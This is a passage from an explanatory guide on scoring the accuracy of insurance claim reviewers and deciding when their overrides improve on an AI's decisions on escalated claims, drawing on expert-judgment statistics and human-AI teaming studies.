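Elena makes 12 + V − 58 = V − 46 errors, and Farid makes 2 + V − 38 = V − 36. Farid makes ten more errors whatever V is, so the insurer can rank the two without learning the correct decision on any refused claim. With only 100 claims each, chance could easily hide a gap of this size, so the insurer would need several hundred each. It also has to draw them at random from claims that either reviewer could have received, such as all the water claims that arrive while both are on duty.

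This comparison shows who is better but not how good either is. To find out, the insurer has to investigate a random sample of refused claims. Thirty inspections at $3,000 each would cost $90,000, but they would also show how many valid claims the insurer refuses, which it has reason to want to know anyway.

### What agreement among reviewers can reveal

Agreement is the cheapest source, because nobody needs to know the right answer to any case. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates from the pattern of their answers alone. They had medical records in mind, but the method works for any cases that several people have judged:

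1. Take the majority verdict on each claim as a provisional answer.
2. Use these answers to estimate each reviewer's error rates, separately for burst pipes and slow leaks.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for each claim, giving more weight to reviewers who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Step 3 can overturn a majority. Suppose burst pipes and slow leaks are equally common. One reviewer with an estimated accuracy of 90% chooses "slow leak", and two reviewers with estimated accuracies of 60% each choose "burst". The odds of a slow leak are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. This assumes that, for a given true cause, one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

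Kurvers and colleagues propose something simpler for questions with two possible answers, which is to pick the people who agree most often with everyone else. If a reviewer is right with probability p and a colleague with probability q, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If a colleague is right 80% of the time, a reviewer with 90% accuracy agrees with them on 74% of claims, and a reviewer with 70% accuracy agrees on 62%. The more accurate reviewer agrees more often as long as the colleague is right more than half the time. If the colleague were right only 40% of the time, the more accurate reviewer would agree on 42% of claims and the less accurate one on 46%.

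The method did well on four sets of real data where Kurvers and colleagues knew the truth:

| Task | People | Cases | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding breast cancer in mammograms | 101 | 155 | 0.56 |
| Recognising melanoma in images of skin | 40 | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasting geopolitical events | 90 | 94 | 0.84 |
| Deciding which of two cities is larger | 99 | 1,000 | 0.84 |

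About 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to pick out people who then did better than average on other cases. Five reviewers could judge 30 claims each in a total of 15 hours, so an insurer could have a first estimate of their accuracy within a week.

However, people who agreed more with others were more accurate only on cases where the majority was right. Kurvers and colleagues call cases where most people were wrong "wicked". Wicked cases may well be more common among escalated claims than among ordinary ones.

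Both methods fail when reviewers share an error. Suppose five reviewers judge 100 claims. Four of them believe that rust proves a slow leak, which makes them wrong on the same 20 claims and no others. The fifth gets all 100 right. The four always agree with one another and agree with the fifth on 80 claims, so each of them averages 95% agreement with the other reviewers. The fifth averages 80%. The Dawid-Skene method would likewise estimate that the four never err and the fifth is wrong on 20 claims. More claims of the same kind would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

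Reviewers can make the same errors because they had the same training or saw the same AI answer. An insurer that scores reviewers by their agreement with each other should therefore use the verdicts they gave before seeing the AI's answer, and should not count the AI's answer as a vote. It should also include some claims whose true answer is known because someone opened the wall and checked. The Dawid-Skene method can treat these answers as fixed, and they may expose an error that most reviewers share.

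### Why ordinary cases will not do

The cases have to resemble the ones the AI escalates, whichever source supplies the answers. Routine claims are easier to collect, because the insurer has thousands and few are in dispute, but a test on them may hardly separate reviewers, just as the easy cabin baggage library hardly separated screeners. Two reviewers who are right on 98% and 97% of routine claims might score 90% and 70% on escalated ones.

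The mix of answers in the test must also match the mix in the real queue. According to *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, a typical test set has about 20 cancers in 60 cases, while a reader at work sees about one cancer in 100 cases. Buser and colleagues cite research showing that people are less likely to notice a target when it is rare, so a test with many cancers may overstate how many a reader would catch in practice. If 40% of the insurer's escalated claims are invalid, about 40% of its test claims should be invalid too. The insurer can include extra cases of a rare type, such as forged invoices, if it then weights those cases by the type's share of the real queue.

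The safest method is to draw claims at random from the escalated queue and then find out the right answers. Using claims whose answers are already on file is cheaper, but someone chose to investigate those, perhaps because they were large or looked suspicious. A claim that an engineer settled in ten minutes may be much easier than one that still divides two engineers after an inspection. If the insurer drops every claim it can't settle, it removes some of the hardest ones from the test, so it should at least record how many it dropped. It also has to draw a new sample whenever it updates the AI or changes the confidence threshold.

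## Turning a reviewer's record into a score

A score used to route claims needs to account for how many claims a reviewer has judged and what kind they were. The share of correct judgments, among claims where the insurer knows the right answer, is too simple because luck plays a large part in a short record and reviewers rarely judge the same mix of claims.

### What 20 claims can show

Suppose Grace has judged 20 claims with known answers and got 18 right. Her raw score is 90%, but someone who is right only 70% of the time in the long run would do at least as well on about one set of 20 claims in 28. The insurer can express this doubt as a 95% confidence interval, a range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with the record. Wilson's formula for the interval suits short records and high scores. With p for the raw score and n for the number of claims, it is:

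(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For Grace, the interval runs from 70% to 97%. It narrows slowly as the record grows:

| Right answers | Raw score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 72 of 80 | 90% | 81% to 95% |
| 288 of 320 | 90% | 86% to 93% |

Halving the width takes about four times as many claims. At 21 seeded claims a month, Grace would need 15 months to reach 320.

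The formula also assumes that the claims are unrelated. If eight of Grace's 20 came from one housing estate where the builder fitted the same faulty joint, a single insight or misconception could make her right or wrong on all eight. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimated this effect for three panels of experts on political violence, terrorism, and oil and economic growth. Each panel had answered 18 to 21 test questions, many about the same quantity in different regions or years. The questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones, although the estimate depended heavily on how Calleo modelled the links between them. If Grace's 20 claims carried only as much information as 12 unrelated ones, her interval would widen to between 63% and 98%.

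### Shrinkage

Grace's colleague Hugo has judged 200 claims and got 170 right, which is 85%. On raw scores, Grace comes first. Shrinkage pulls each raw score towards the group average, more strongly when the record is short. A simple way to do this is to add the same imaginary record, called a prior, to everyone's real one. If the insurer's reviewers average 80%, the prior might be 32 right answers out of 40:

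score = (right answers + 32) / (claims judged + 40)

Grace then scores 50/60 = 83.3% and Hugo scores 202/240 = 84.2%, so Hugo moves ahead of Grace. Grace's own claims make up a third of her total, while Hugo's make up five-sixths of his.

The size of the prior should depend on how much reviewers really differ. If they are all about equally good, an unusually high score is probably luck, and the prior should be large. With an average accuracy m and a standard deviation s between reviewers' true accuracies, the right size is:

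m(1 − m)/s² − 1

An average of 80% and a standard deviation of about six percentage points give a prior equivalent to about 40 claims. The insurer can estimate the standard deviation by removing the variation in raw scores that chance would produce. Suppose ten reviewers have judged 100 claims each, and their raw scores have a standard deviation of 7.4 points. Chance alone would produce about 4 points, which leaves √(7.4² − 4²), or about 6.2 points.

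Ten reviewers allow only a rough estimate of the prior's size, and Hugo ranks above Grace only if the prior is larger than 25 claims. Even with the prior of 40, the chance that Hugo is more accurate than Grace is only about 54%, so the insurer should treat them as equals until Grace has judged more claims.

An insurer that wants to give some credit for standing can include it in the prior. By the earlier estimate, a reviewer whose standing is one standard deviation above average deserves about one extra percentage point, so the prior would be 81% instead of 80%. That would raise Hugo's score from 84.2% to 84.3%. Standing would matter most for newcomers and matter less as their records grew.

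### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose five reviewers are each right 80% of the time, and each judges 50 test claims. Their scores will differ by chance, and the top score will average between 86% and 87%. With 20 such reviewers, it would average about 90%. An insurer that sent its hardest claims to the top scorer would expect an improvement of at least six points and get none. When that reviewer's accuracy fell back to 80%, a manager might wrongly blame carelessness.

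Shrinkage removes part of this selection effect. With the prior of 40 claims, a reviewer who got 43 of 50 right scores 83.3% instead of 86%. The insurer has to score the chosen reviewer again on claims that weren't used in the selection to get an unbiased figure.

If all its reviewers have judged the same claims, an insurer can also test whether they differ at all. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, ran this test on 49 panels of experts who had answered questions with known answers. For each question, they shuffled the panel's answers at random among its members, which removed any real difference between people, and they repeated this 1,000 times per panel. In 36 of the 49 panels, the best expert's calibration score was higher than the typical best score after shuffling. If experts did not differ, that would happen in about half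 the panels, so some of the differences are real. In the other 13 panels, the best expert's score was no higher than chance would typically produce.

### Harder claims and different kinds of claims

Differences between questions can be much larger than differences between people. In one of the panels, 20 experts on ice sheets answered 16 questions by giving a range of likely values. Nane and Cooke calculated where the true value fell within each expert's range. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in these positions, while differences between experts explained less than 2%.

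A reviewer's raw score may therefore mostly reflect the claims they received. Suppose a supervisor gives Ines most of the harder claims and Jonas most of the easier ones:

| | Easier claims | Harder claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 19 of 20 (95%) | 60 of 80 (75%) | 79% |
| Jonas | 72 of 80 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 86% |

Ines is more accurate than Jonas on both kinds of claim but seven points less accurate overall. To compare them fairly, the insurer can weight each person's two accuracy rates by the share of each kind of claim in the real queue. If half the escalated claims are hard, Ines scores 85% and Jonas 80%.

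Someone first has to sort the claims by difficulty. The AI's stated confidence offers a rough guide. If many reviewers have judged overlapping sets of claims, the insurer can instead use a statistical model that estimates everyone's skill and every claim's difficulty together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance p of a right answer follows from:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = skill − difficulty

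A reviewer with a skill of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly judging a claim of difficulty 0 and a 73% chance of correctly judging one of difficulty 1. The model assumes that the same claims are harder for every reviewer, which is false when reviewers specialise.

In that case, the insurer needs separate scores for water damage, forged invoices and so on. If Hugo's 200 claims are split equally among five types, he has only 40 of each, and a score of 34 out of 40 has a confidence interval from 71% to 93%. The insurer can reduce the noise by shrinking each of Hugo's scores towards his overall score. Suppose he is right on all ten forged invoices he has seen and on 84% of claims overall. With a prior equivalent to 20 claims, his score on forged invoices is (10 + 16.8)/30 = 89%.

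Separate scores are more worthwhile the more ability varies by type. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested this with a panel of AI language models. One overall score per model worked well when quality was fairly consistent across subjects, and extra test questions made the subject-level scores more stable. People may specialise more or less than language models, so the insurer should check its own records.

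### What each mistake costs

Anna and Ben, the reviewers from the earlier example, make different kinds of mistakes: Ben catches more of the invalid claims, and Anna refuses fewer of the valid ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims are invalid, Anna makes far fewer errors. But the insurer might decide that a miss (paying an invalid claim) costs ten times as much as a false alarm (refusing a valid one):

| | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Cost if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 1 |
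|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20 | 30 | 50 | 230 |
| Ben | 5 | 120 | 125 | 170 |

Ben now comes first despite making two and a half times as many errors. The two would tie if a miss counted six times as much as a false alarm. If a wrongful refusal instead counted ten times as much as a wrongful payment, Anna would come first with the lower total, 320 to Ben's 1,205.

This ratio is a policy choice, so the accountable owner should set it and write it down before seeing anyone's scores. Otherwise a manager who prefers Ben can pick a ratio above six.

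### Scoring stated confidence

When reviewers state how sure they are, the insurer can score their confidence as well as their verdicts. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over all claims, so lower is better. Rastogi and colleagues used the same squared error for authors' predictions. A reviewer who is 90% sure of a slow leak scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it was one and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it wasn't. A reviewer who always says "50%" scores 0.25.

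Exaggerating confidence worsens a reviewer's score on average. A reviewer who believes there is a 70% chance of a slow leak can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.25 by claiming to be 90% sure.

The Brier score can also separate people with equal accuracy. Here are three reviewers who each get 80 of 100 claims right:

| Stated confidence in the verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|
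| 95% on every claim | 0.18 |
| 80% on every claim | 0.16 |
| 96% on 50 claims (48 right) and 64% on the other 50 (32 right) | 0.13 |

The reviewer who always says "95%" is overconfident. The one who always says "80%" is well calibrated, but that constant answer doesn't show which claims need a second look. The reviewer with the best score is also well calibrated, and gives lower confidence to the claims that are more likely to need a second look.

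Nane and Cooke warn that a good Brier score can hide bad calibration. They imagine two forecasters who each make 1,000 predictions of rain, spread evenly between 5% and 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with a forecast below 50% and on 99% of the days with a forecast above 50%, so rain is almost certain when the forecast is 65%. Despite this poor calibration, the second forecaster gets the better score, 0.09 compared with 0.17 on the scale used here, where lower is better.

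But the second forecaster is the better choice for a routing rule. Anyone who read each forecast as "rain" or "no rain" would be right 99% of the time with the second forecaster and 75% with the first. The insurer can also correct such a reviewer's numbers once it knows that "65%" means "99%".

### Cooke's classical model

The Brier score suits questions with a yes-or-no answer. Some escalated claims turn on a quantity, such as what a repair should cost. Roger Cooke developed a method for scoring experts on such questions in the late 1980s, known as the classical model, and analysts have applied it to volcanic eruptions, nuclear safety and food-borne disease. It works as follows:

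1. Each expert answers a set of calibration questions, often ten, whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance.
2. The analyst counts how many true values fall below the low value, between the low and middle values, between the middle and high values, and above the high value. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the long-run shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
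3. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these shares by at least as much through chance.
4. The informativeness score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower.
5. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off.
6. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' answers to the question that matters.

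In step 3, the analyst measures the mismatch as 2N × Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions, s is the observed share in each of the four ranges, and p is the expected share. The analyst then converts the result into a probability using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two adjusters estimate ten repair costs. For the first, the true costs fall into the four ranges 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, which gives a mismatch of 0.89 and a calibration score of 0.83. The second adjuster's ranges are too narrow, so the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, which gives a mismatch of 15.0 and a calibration score of 0.002. Even with twice the first adjuster's informativeness score, the second would get less than 0.5% of the total weight. An expert scored this way therefore cannot make up for bad calibration with narrow ranges, whereas the second rain forecaster could make up for it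 with bold predictions.

People outside the usual circle of experts can also do well when scored with the model. Sparks, Aspinall and colleagues (2021), in *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*, asked 27 senior staff at English primary schools how many people pupils and staff met at close range each day, before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The teachers first answered seven calibration questions. As a group, they did about as well as many other groups of experts. Fewer of them had extremely low calibration scores than in a medical panel of the same size, although their ranges were generally wider. Each panel answered questions from its own field, so the result does not mean that teachers could replace doctors, but it suggests that an insurer should test its adjusters before assuming that engineers are better judges of repair costs.

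The 27 teachers' calibration scores also varied widely. The best two scored 0.18, the worst scored about four in a billion, and only three scored above 0.05. All 27 held senior positions, so job titles would have been little help in finding those three. Each teacher answered only seven questions, so some of the gap must be luck.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

The obvious alternative to weighting experts by their scores is to weight them equally. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early comparison in which performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. It criticizes the comparison because the weights were judged by Cooke's own formula, on the same questions used to set them. This is like choosing the best of five reviewers by score and then citing that same score as evidence of the reviewer's accuracy. Clemen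 (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well the method would do on other questions.

Researchers can rarely check this directly, because analysts consult experts mainly about things nobody can measure. Instead, researchers use cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the calibration questions and testing them on the rest. When Clemen did this for 14 studies, leaving out one question at a time, performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance.

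In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) argue that leaving out one question is an unfair test of performance weights. They imagine ten coin tosses with five heads and five tails. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and the other at 20%, so both deserve equal weight, and their average forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert, who gets four times the second's weight. The combined forecast then gives only a 32% chance of tails for the omitted toss, which was a tail.

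Colson and Cooke instead set the weights with 80% of the questions, tested them on the other 20% and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights scored better on average in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the analysis and found the same in 42 of 49 studies. Performance weights did better because they produced narrower ranges. On calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5.

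Cooke co-wrote both analyses, and both still use his formula to decide which weights are better. But performance weights also did well on a simpler test by another team, according to Colson and Cooke. The team checked 75 million predictions on questions that were not used to set the weights, and the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of them. These predictions came from only 62 studies, so they are far from independent.

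Cross-validation can also overstate how well performance weights work. Calleo points out that if a random split puts related questions in both halves, experts who happened to be right about one surprise affecting those questions do well in both. Keeping related questions in the same half would make the test fairer.

Performance weights therefore seem to have a modest advantage, and only if the test is long enough. Colson and Cooke found that experts' weights varied widely when based on a few questions and stabilized once they were based on about 70% of the questions. Equal weights avoid this instability. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) notes that equal weights are often hard to improve on in forecasting, and that equal performance is a plausible assumption when nobody is sure who is better.

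The dispute concerns how to average a panel, whereas an escalated claim usually goes to one person. Assigning claims to whoever is available is the closest equivalent to equal weights. With shrinkage, reviewers with no record all get the same score, so the insurer can start by assigning claims this way and rely more on scores as the evidence grows. Cooke and colleagues' analysis of the classical model also offers some support for relying on one person. In studies where performance weighting gave all the weight to the best expert, its combined score was about twice that of equal weighting, compared with 1.4 times in the other studies. The gain depended mainly on how good the best expert was, so an insurer whose top reviewers have nearly equal scores after shrinkage has little to gain from choosing between them.

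## Checking that a reviewer improves on the AI

The reviewer with the best score may still be less accurate than the AI. Before relying on a reviewer, the insurer should compare their decisions with those the AI would have made on the same claims.

### The override condition

Let a be the AI's accuracy on escalated claims. A reviewer who sees its answers fixes a share f of its errors, by replacing a wrong answer with the right one, and spoils a share s of its correct answers through wrongful overrides. The accuracy of the final decisions is then:

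final accuracy = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × f

The reviewer helps only by fixing more answers than they spoil, which requires:

f / s > a / (1 − a)

The insurer's AI is right on 700 of the 1,000 escalated claims. A reviewer who fixes half of its 300 errors and spoils 10% of its correct answers corrects 150 claims and gets 70 wrong, so accuracy rises to 78%. If the reviewer spoiled 25% of the correct answers instead, 175 claims would become wrong and accuracy would fall to 67.5%.

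The condition becomes much stricter as the AI improves:

| AI's accuracy on escalated claims | f must be more than | A reviewer who fixes half the errors must spoil less than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × s | 50% |
| 70% | 2.3 × s | 21% |
| 80% | 4 × s | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 × s | 5.6% |

David, the sceptical reviewer who overrides 20% of the AI's right answers, could not improve on an AI with 90% accuracy even if he fixed every error. In 1,000 claims, he would fix 100 wrong answers but override 180 right ones.

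A reviewer's accuracy should be compared with the AI's accuracy on escalated claims, where the AI is weakest. A reviewer who is right on 78% of escalated claims removes 80 errors a month, even though the insurer's AI is right on 94.3% of all 10,000 claims. At six minutes a claim, the review takes 100 hours, or 75 minutes for each error removed.

To compare a reviewer with the AI, the software has to record the AI's answer to every escalated claim, however unsure it was. Suppose a reviewer judges 200 such claims with known answers, fixes 30 of the AI's errors and spoils 14 correct answers. Only these 44 claims distinguish the reviewer from the AI. If fixing and spoiling were equally likely, a reviewer would do at least this well about 1% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. If one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, the insurer should give it more weight. In breast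 screening, for example, a simple count would treat a cancer that arbiters dismiss as no worse than a needless recall.

### Overrides in seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, express the condition in terms of overrides. They consider yes-or-no questions where the AI is more accurate than the person, and assume that when the two agree, their shared answer is final. The combination is then more accurate than either alone if and only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the insurer's two examples, the reviewers are right in 68% and 46% of their overrides.

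Campagner and colleagues also compiled results from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Their counts give the following figures for three of the studies:

| Task | AI alone | Clinicians alone | AI's errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 70% | 59% | 29% | 17% | 66% |
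| Knee scans | 80% | 76% | 66% | 20% | 77% |
| Bowel lesions on video | 73% | 77% | 42% | 5.5% | 80% |

The radiologists who read the knee scans corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors, but their final answers were still less accurate than the AI's own. The share of errors they corrected was 3.3 times the share of correct answers they made wrong, and it had to be 4.1 times to break even. The doctors who judged bowel lesions corrected a smaller share of the AI's errors but made very few of its correct answers wrong.

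Clinicians and the AI together were more accurate than either alone in three of the seven studies, and in all three the clinicians started out at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI started out more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest a different cause. When clinicians in those four studies were wrong at first and the AI was right, they kept their wrong answer 59% to 84% of the time. They gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 9% to 15% of the time. They therefore lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, perhaps because they had already committed to a diagnosis. The AI was simulated in five of the seven studies, so clinicians may react differently to a system they know.

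### What hundreds of experiments found

The largest body of evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of experiments in which people worked with generative AI. AI agents search for papers, extract the results and update the analysis as new work appears. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers.

The researchers used Hedges' g to combine measures as different as accuracy, speed and writing quality. This is the difference between two groups' average results, divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it.

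But the combination did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone, with a g of −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This comparison was possible for only 171 results, from 54 experiments that had also tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the loss to −0.20. The comparison is a little too strict when the person and the AI are almost equally good, because the better of two noisy scores tends to be too high, as does the top score among equally good reviewers.

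The average of −0.35 is not a reliable forecast for an insurer's own reviewers. In both comparisons, about 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so some combinations did much better than the average and others much worse. Many of the pooled tasks also have little in common with cases an AI escalates because it is unsure.

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features, known as moderators, that might explain the differences. AI helped people more when it performed better than they did. When the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, the combination did better compared with people alone and with the better of the person and the AI. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI explained its output. These findings are exploratory because the features overlap across experiments and the researchers did not correct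 for testing many of them. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from others in their participants, AI or task.

The automation may also have introduced errors. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from a different developer, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers. It found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked.

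*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier meta-analysis by the same team, covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. The overall result was similar, with the combination doing worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI (g = −0.54).

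Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. The override condition gives another reason, because a more accurate AI leaves reviewers fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to wrongly overturn. Either way, an insurer is most likely to gain from review on the kinds of claim where its reviewers are more accurate than the AI before seeing its answer.

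### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

Experiments usually involve volunteers and short tasks, but *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied professionals at work. Between 2016 and 2020, 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States decided in 37,855 cases whether to release the defendant before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, much as a claims reviewer decides from a file. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

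By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one of equal skill, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

1. They measured the share of defendants a judge released, and the rate of misconduct among them.
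2. They supposed that the algorithm had released the same share, starting with the lowest risk scores.
3. Judges had detained some of those people, which creates the missing-outcome problem. The researchers used the fact that cases went to judges almost at random within each shift. For defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone.
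4. They subtracted the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate from the judge's.

If the algorithm released just over 80% of defendants, for example, about 13.8% of them would commit misconduct. If a judge released the same share and 16% of them committed misconduct, the judge would be 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. After allowing for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. The 69% estimate has a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, but would have been 14.7% if they had been chosen at random.

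The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues compared a group likely to contain these judges with the rest. The two groups had a similar number of years of experience. They also overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. The only background that made a statistically significant difference was previous police work, which made a judge less likely to be in the better group. Because the researchers tested eight characteristics, one such result could easily be chance.

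The better judges seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm did not have. The weaker ones gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating factors noted in the report. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

The differences between judges persisted over time. Performance in the earlier and later halves of each judge's cases correlated at 0.64 after an adjustment for noise. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, most individual estimates were too imprecise to show whether the judge beat the algorithm. An insurer that knows the right answer to each test claim can learn more from each one, because it doesn't have to estimate what would have happened after a different decision.

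The results assume that the extrapolation in step 3 is sound and that the judges had no other aims. Angelova and colleagues tested both assumptions. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that, at least 87% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. They reached similar conclusions when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new arrests for violent crimes.

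Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random half of 1,891 cases. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and following them automatically would have produced more errors than the judge made, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble without it.

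The two studies do not directly contradict each other. In the cases where the judge did not see the Wisconsin algorithm's advice, the algorithm recommended cash bail in about 37% and the judge imposed it in 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore compared a stricter policy with a more lenient one, whereas Angelova and colleagues held strictness constant and compared only the ability to tell risky defendants from safe ones. The algorithms also differed. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) likewise find mixed results and little evidence on when judges' overrides help. An insurer needs its own figures, and should set a sensible threshold for the AI to refuse claims before comparing it with any reviewer.

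### What theorems on human-AI teams prove

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no fixed rule for combining the two opinions, such as following whichever is more confident, is safe in every situation. The proof assumes a yes-or-no question, perfectly calibrated parties and a rule that sees only the probabilities the parties state. Under these assumptions, any rule that never does worse than the less accurate party must always follow the same party, except when another is completely certain.

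An example with 100 claims shows how confidence can mislead:

| Claims | AI's answer | Reviewer's answer | Truth | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Leak, 80% sure | Burst, 60% sure | Burst | Wrong |
| 15 | Burst, 60% sure | Leak, 80% sure | Burst | Wrong |
| 60 | Leak, 80% sure | Leak, 80% sure | Leak | Right |
| 10 | Burst, 60% sure | Burst, 60% sure | Leak | Wrong |

The AI and the reviewer are each right on 75 of the 100 claims, and both are perfectly calibrated. For example, each is 80% sure of a leak on 75 claims, of which 60 are leaks. Yet taking the more confident answer on each claim gives the right answer on only 60 of the 100. Calibration shows how often each is right overall, but not which one is right when they disagree.

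The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not show that collaboration usually fails. An insurer with records of past disagreements could see that the less confident answer was right in all 30 of them and choose its rule accordingly. A reviewer who reads the file also has more information than two probabilities. Peng and colleagues conclude from the exception for certainty that one party can make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious mistakes. A reviewer who has an engineer's photograph of the open wall may be close enough to certain to make such a correction, but feeling 95% sure may not be enough.

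Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that combining a person's judgment with an AI's can beat the better of the two only if the correlation between their errors stays below a threshold. Their model assumes that the evidence available to each follows a bell curve, and that a rule combines their answers and confidence. When the person and the AI are equally accurate, they put the threshold at roughly that shared accuracy, so 0.75 if both are right 75% of the time.

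This limit is doubtful as a theorem. Guo and colleagues only sketch the proofs, and say their formula is exact only when accuracy is near 50%. At 80% accuracy, the formula gives a threshold of 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1. The claim that gains are impossible above the threshold also fails in a simple case. Suppose two parties are each right 75% of the time and their evidence is correlated at 0.95, so their errors are correlated at about 0.78. Following whichever party has the stronger evidence gives the same answer as adding their evidence together, which cancels a little of the noise and raises accuracy to about 75.3%.

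The gain in that case is tiny, and a weaker claim is plausible: the more the reviewer and the AI make the same mistakes, the less an insurer can gain by combining them. In 4,000 pairings of people with image-recognition systems, Guo and colleagues report an average gain of 4.2 percentage points below their threshold and 0.3 points above it. The 0.3-point gain could be due to chance.

### When no reviewer beats the AI

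Suppose the best reviewer is right on 65% of the escalated claims and the AI on 70%. The insurer can choose between several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Accuracy on escalated claims |
|---|---|
| The reviewer decides | 65% |
| The AI decides | 70% |
| The AI decides, but the reviewer overrides when sure | 72% |
| The AI decides, and an engineer inspects 50 claims where the two disagree | 72% |
| The AI and two reviewers vote | 74% |

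The third arrangement assumes that, of 100 claims the reviewer is sure about, the reviewer gets 90 right and the AI gets 70 right. The insurer has to check this assumption against past claims, because of what Peng and colleagues proved about confidence. It can also check each type of claim separately, and let the reviewer decide only the types on which the reviewer is more accurate. It can check each reviewer separately too. Angelova and colleagues suggest learning from the most skilled decision-makers and constraining the least skilled.

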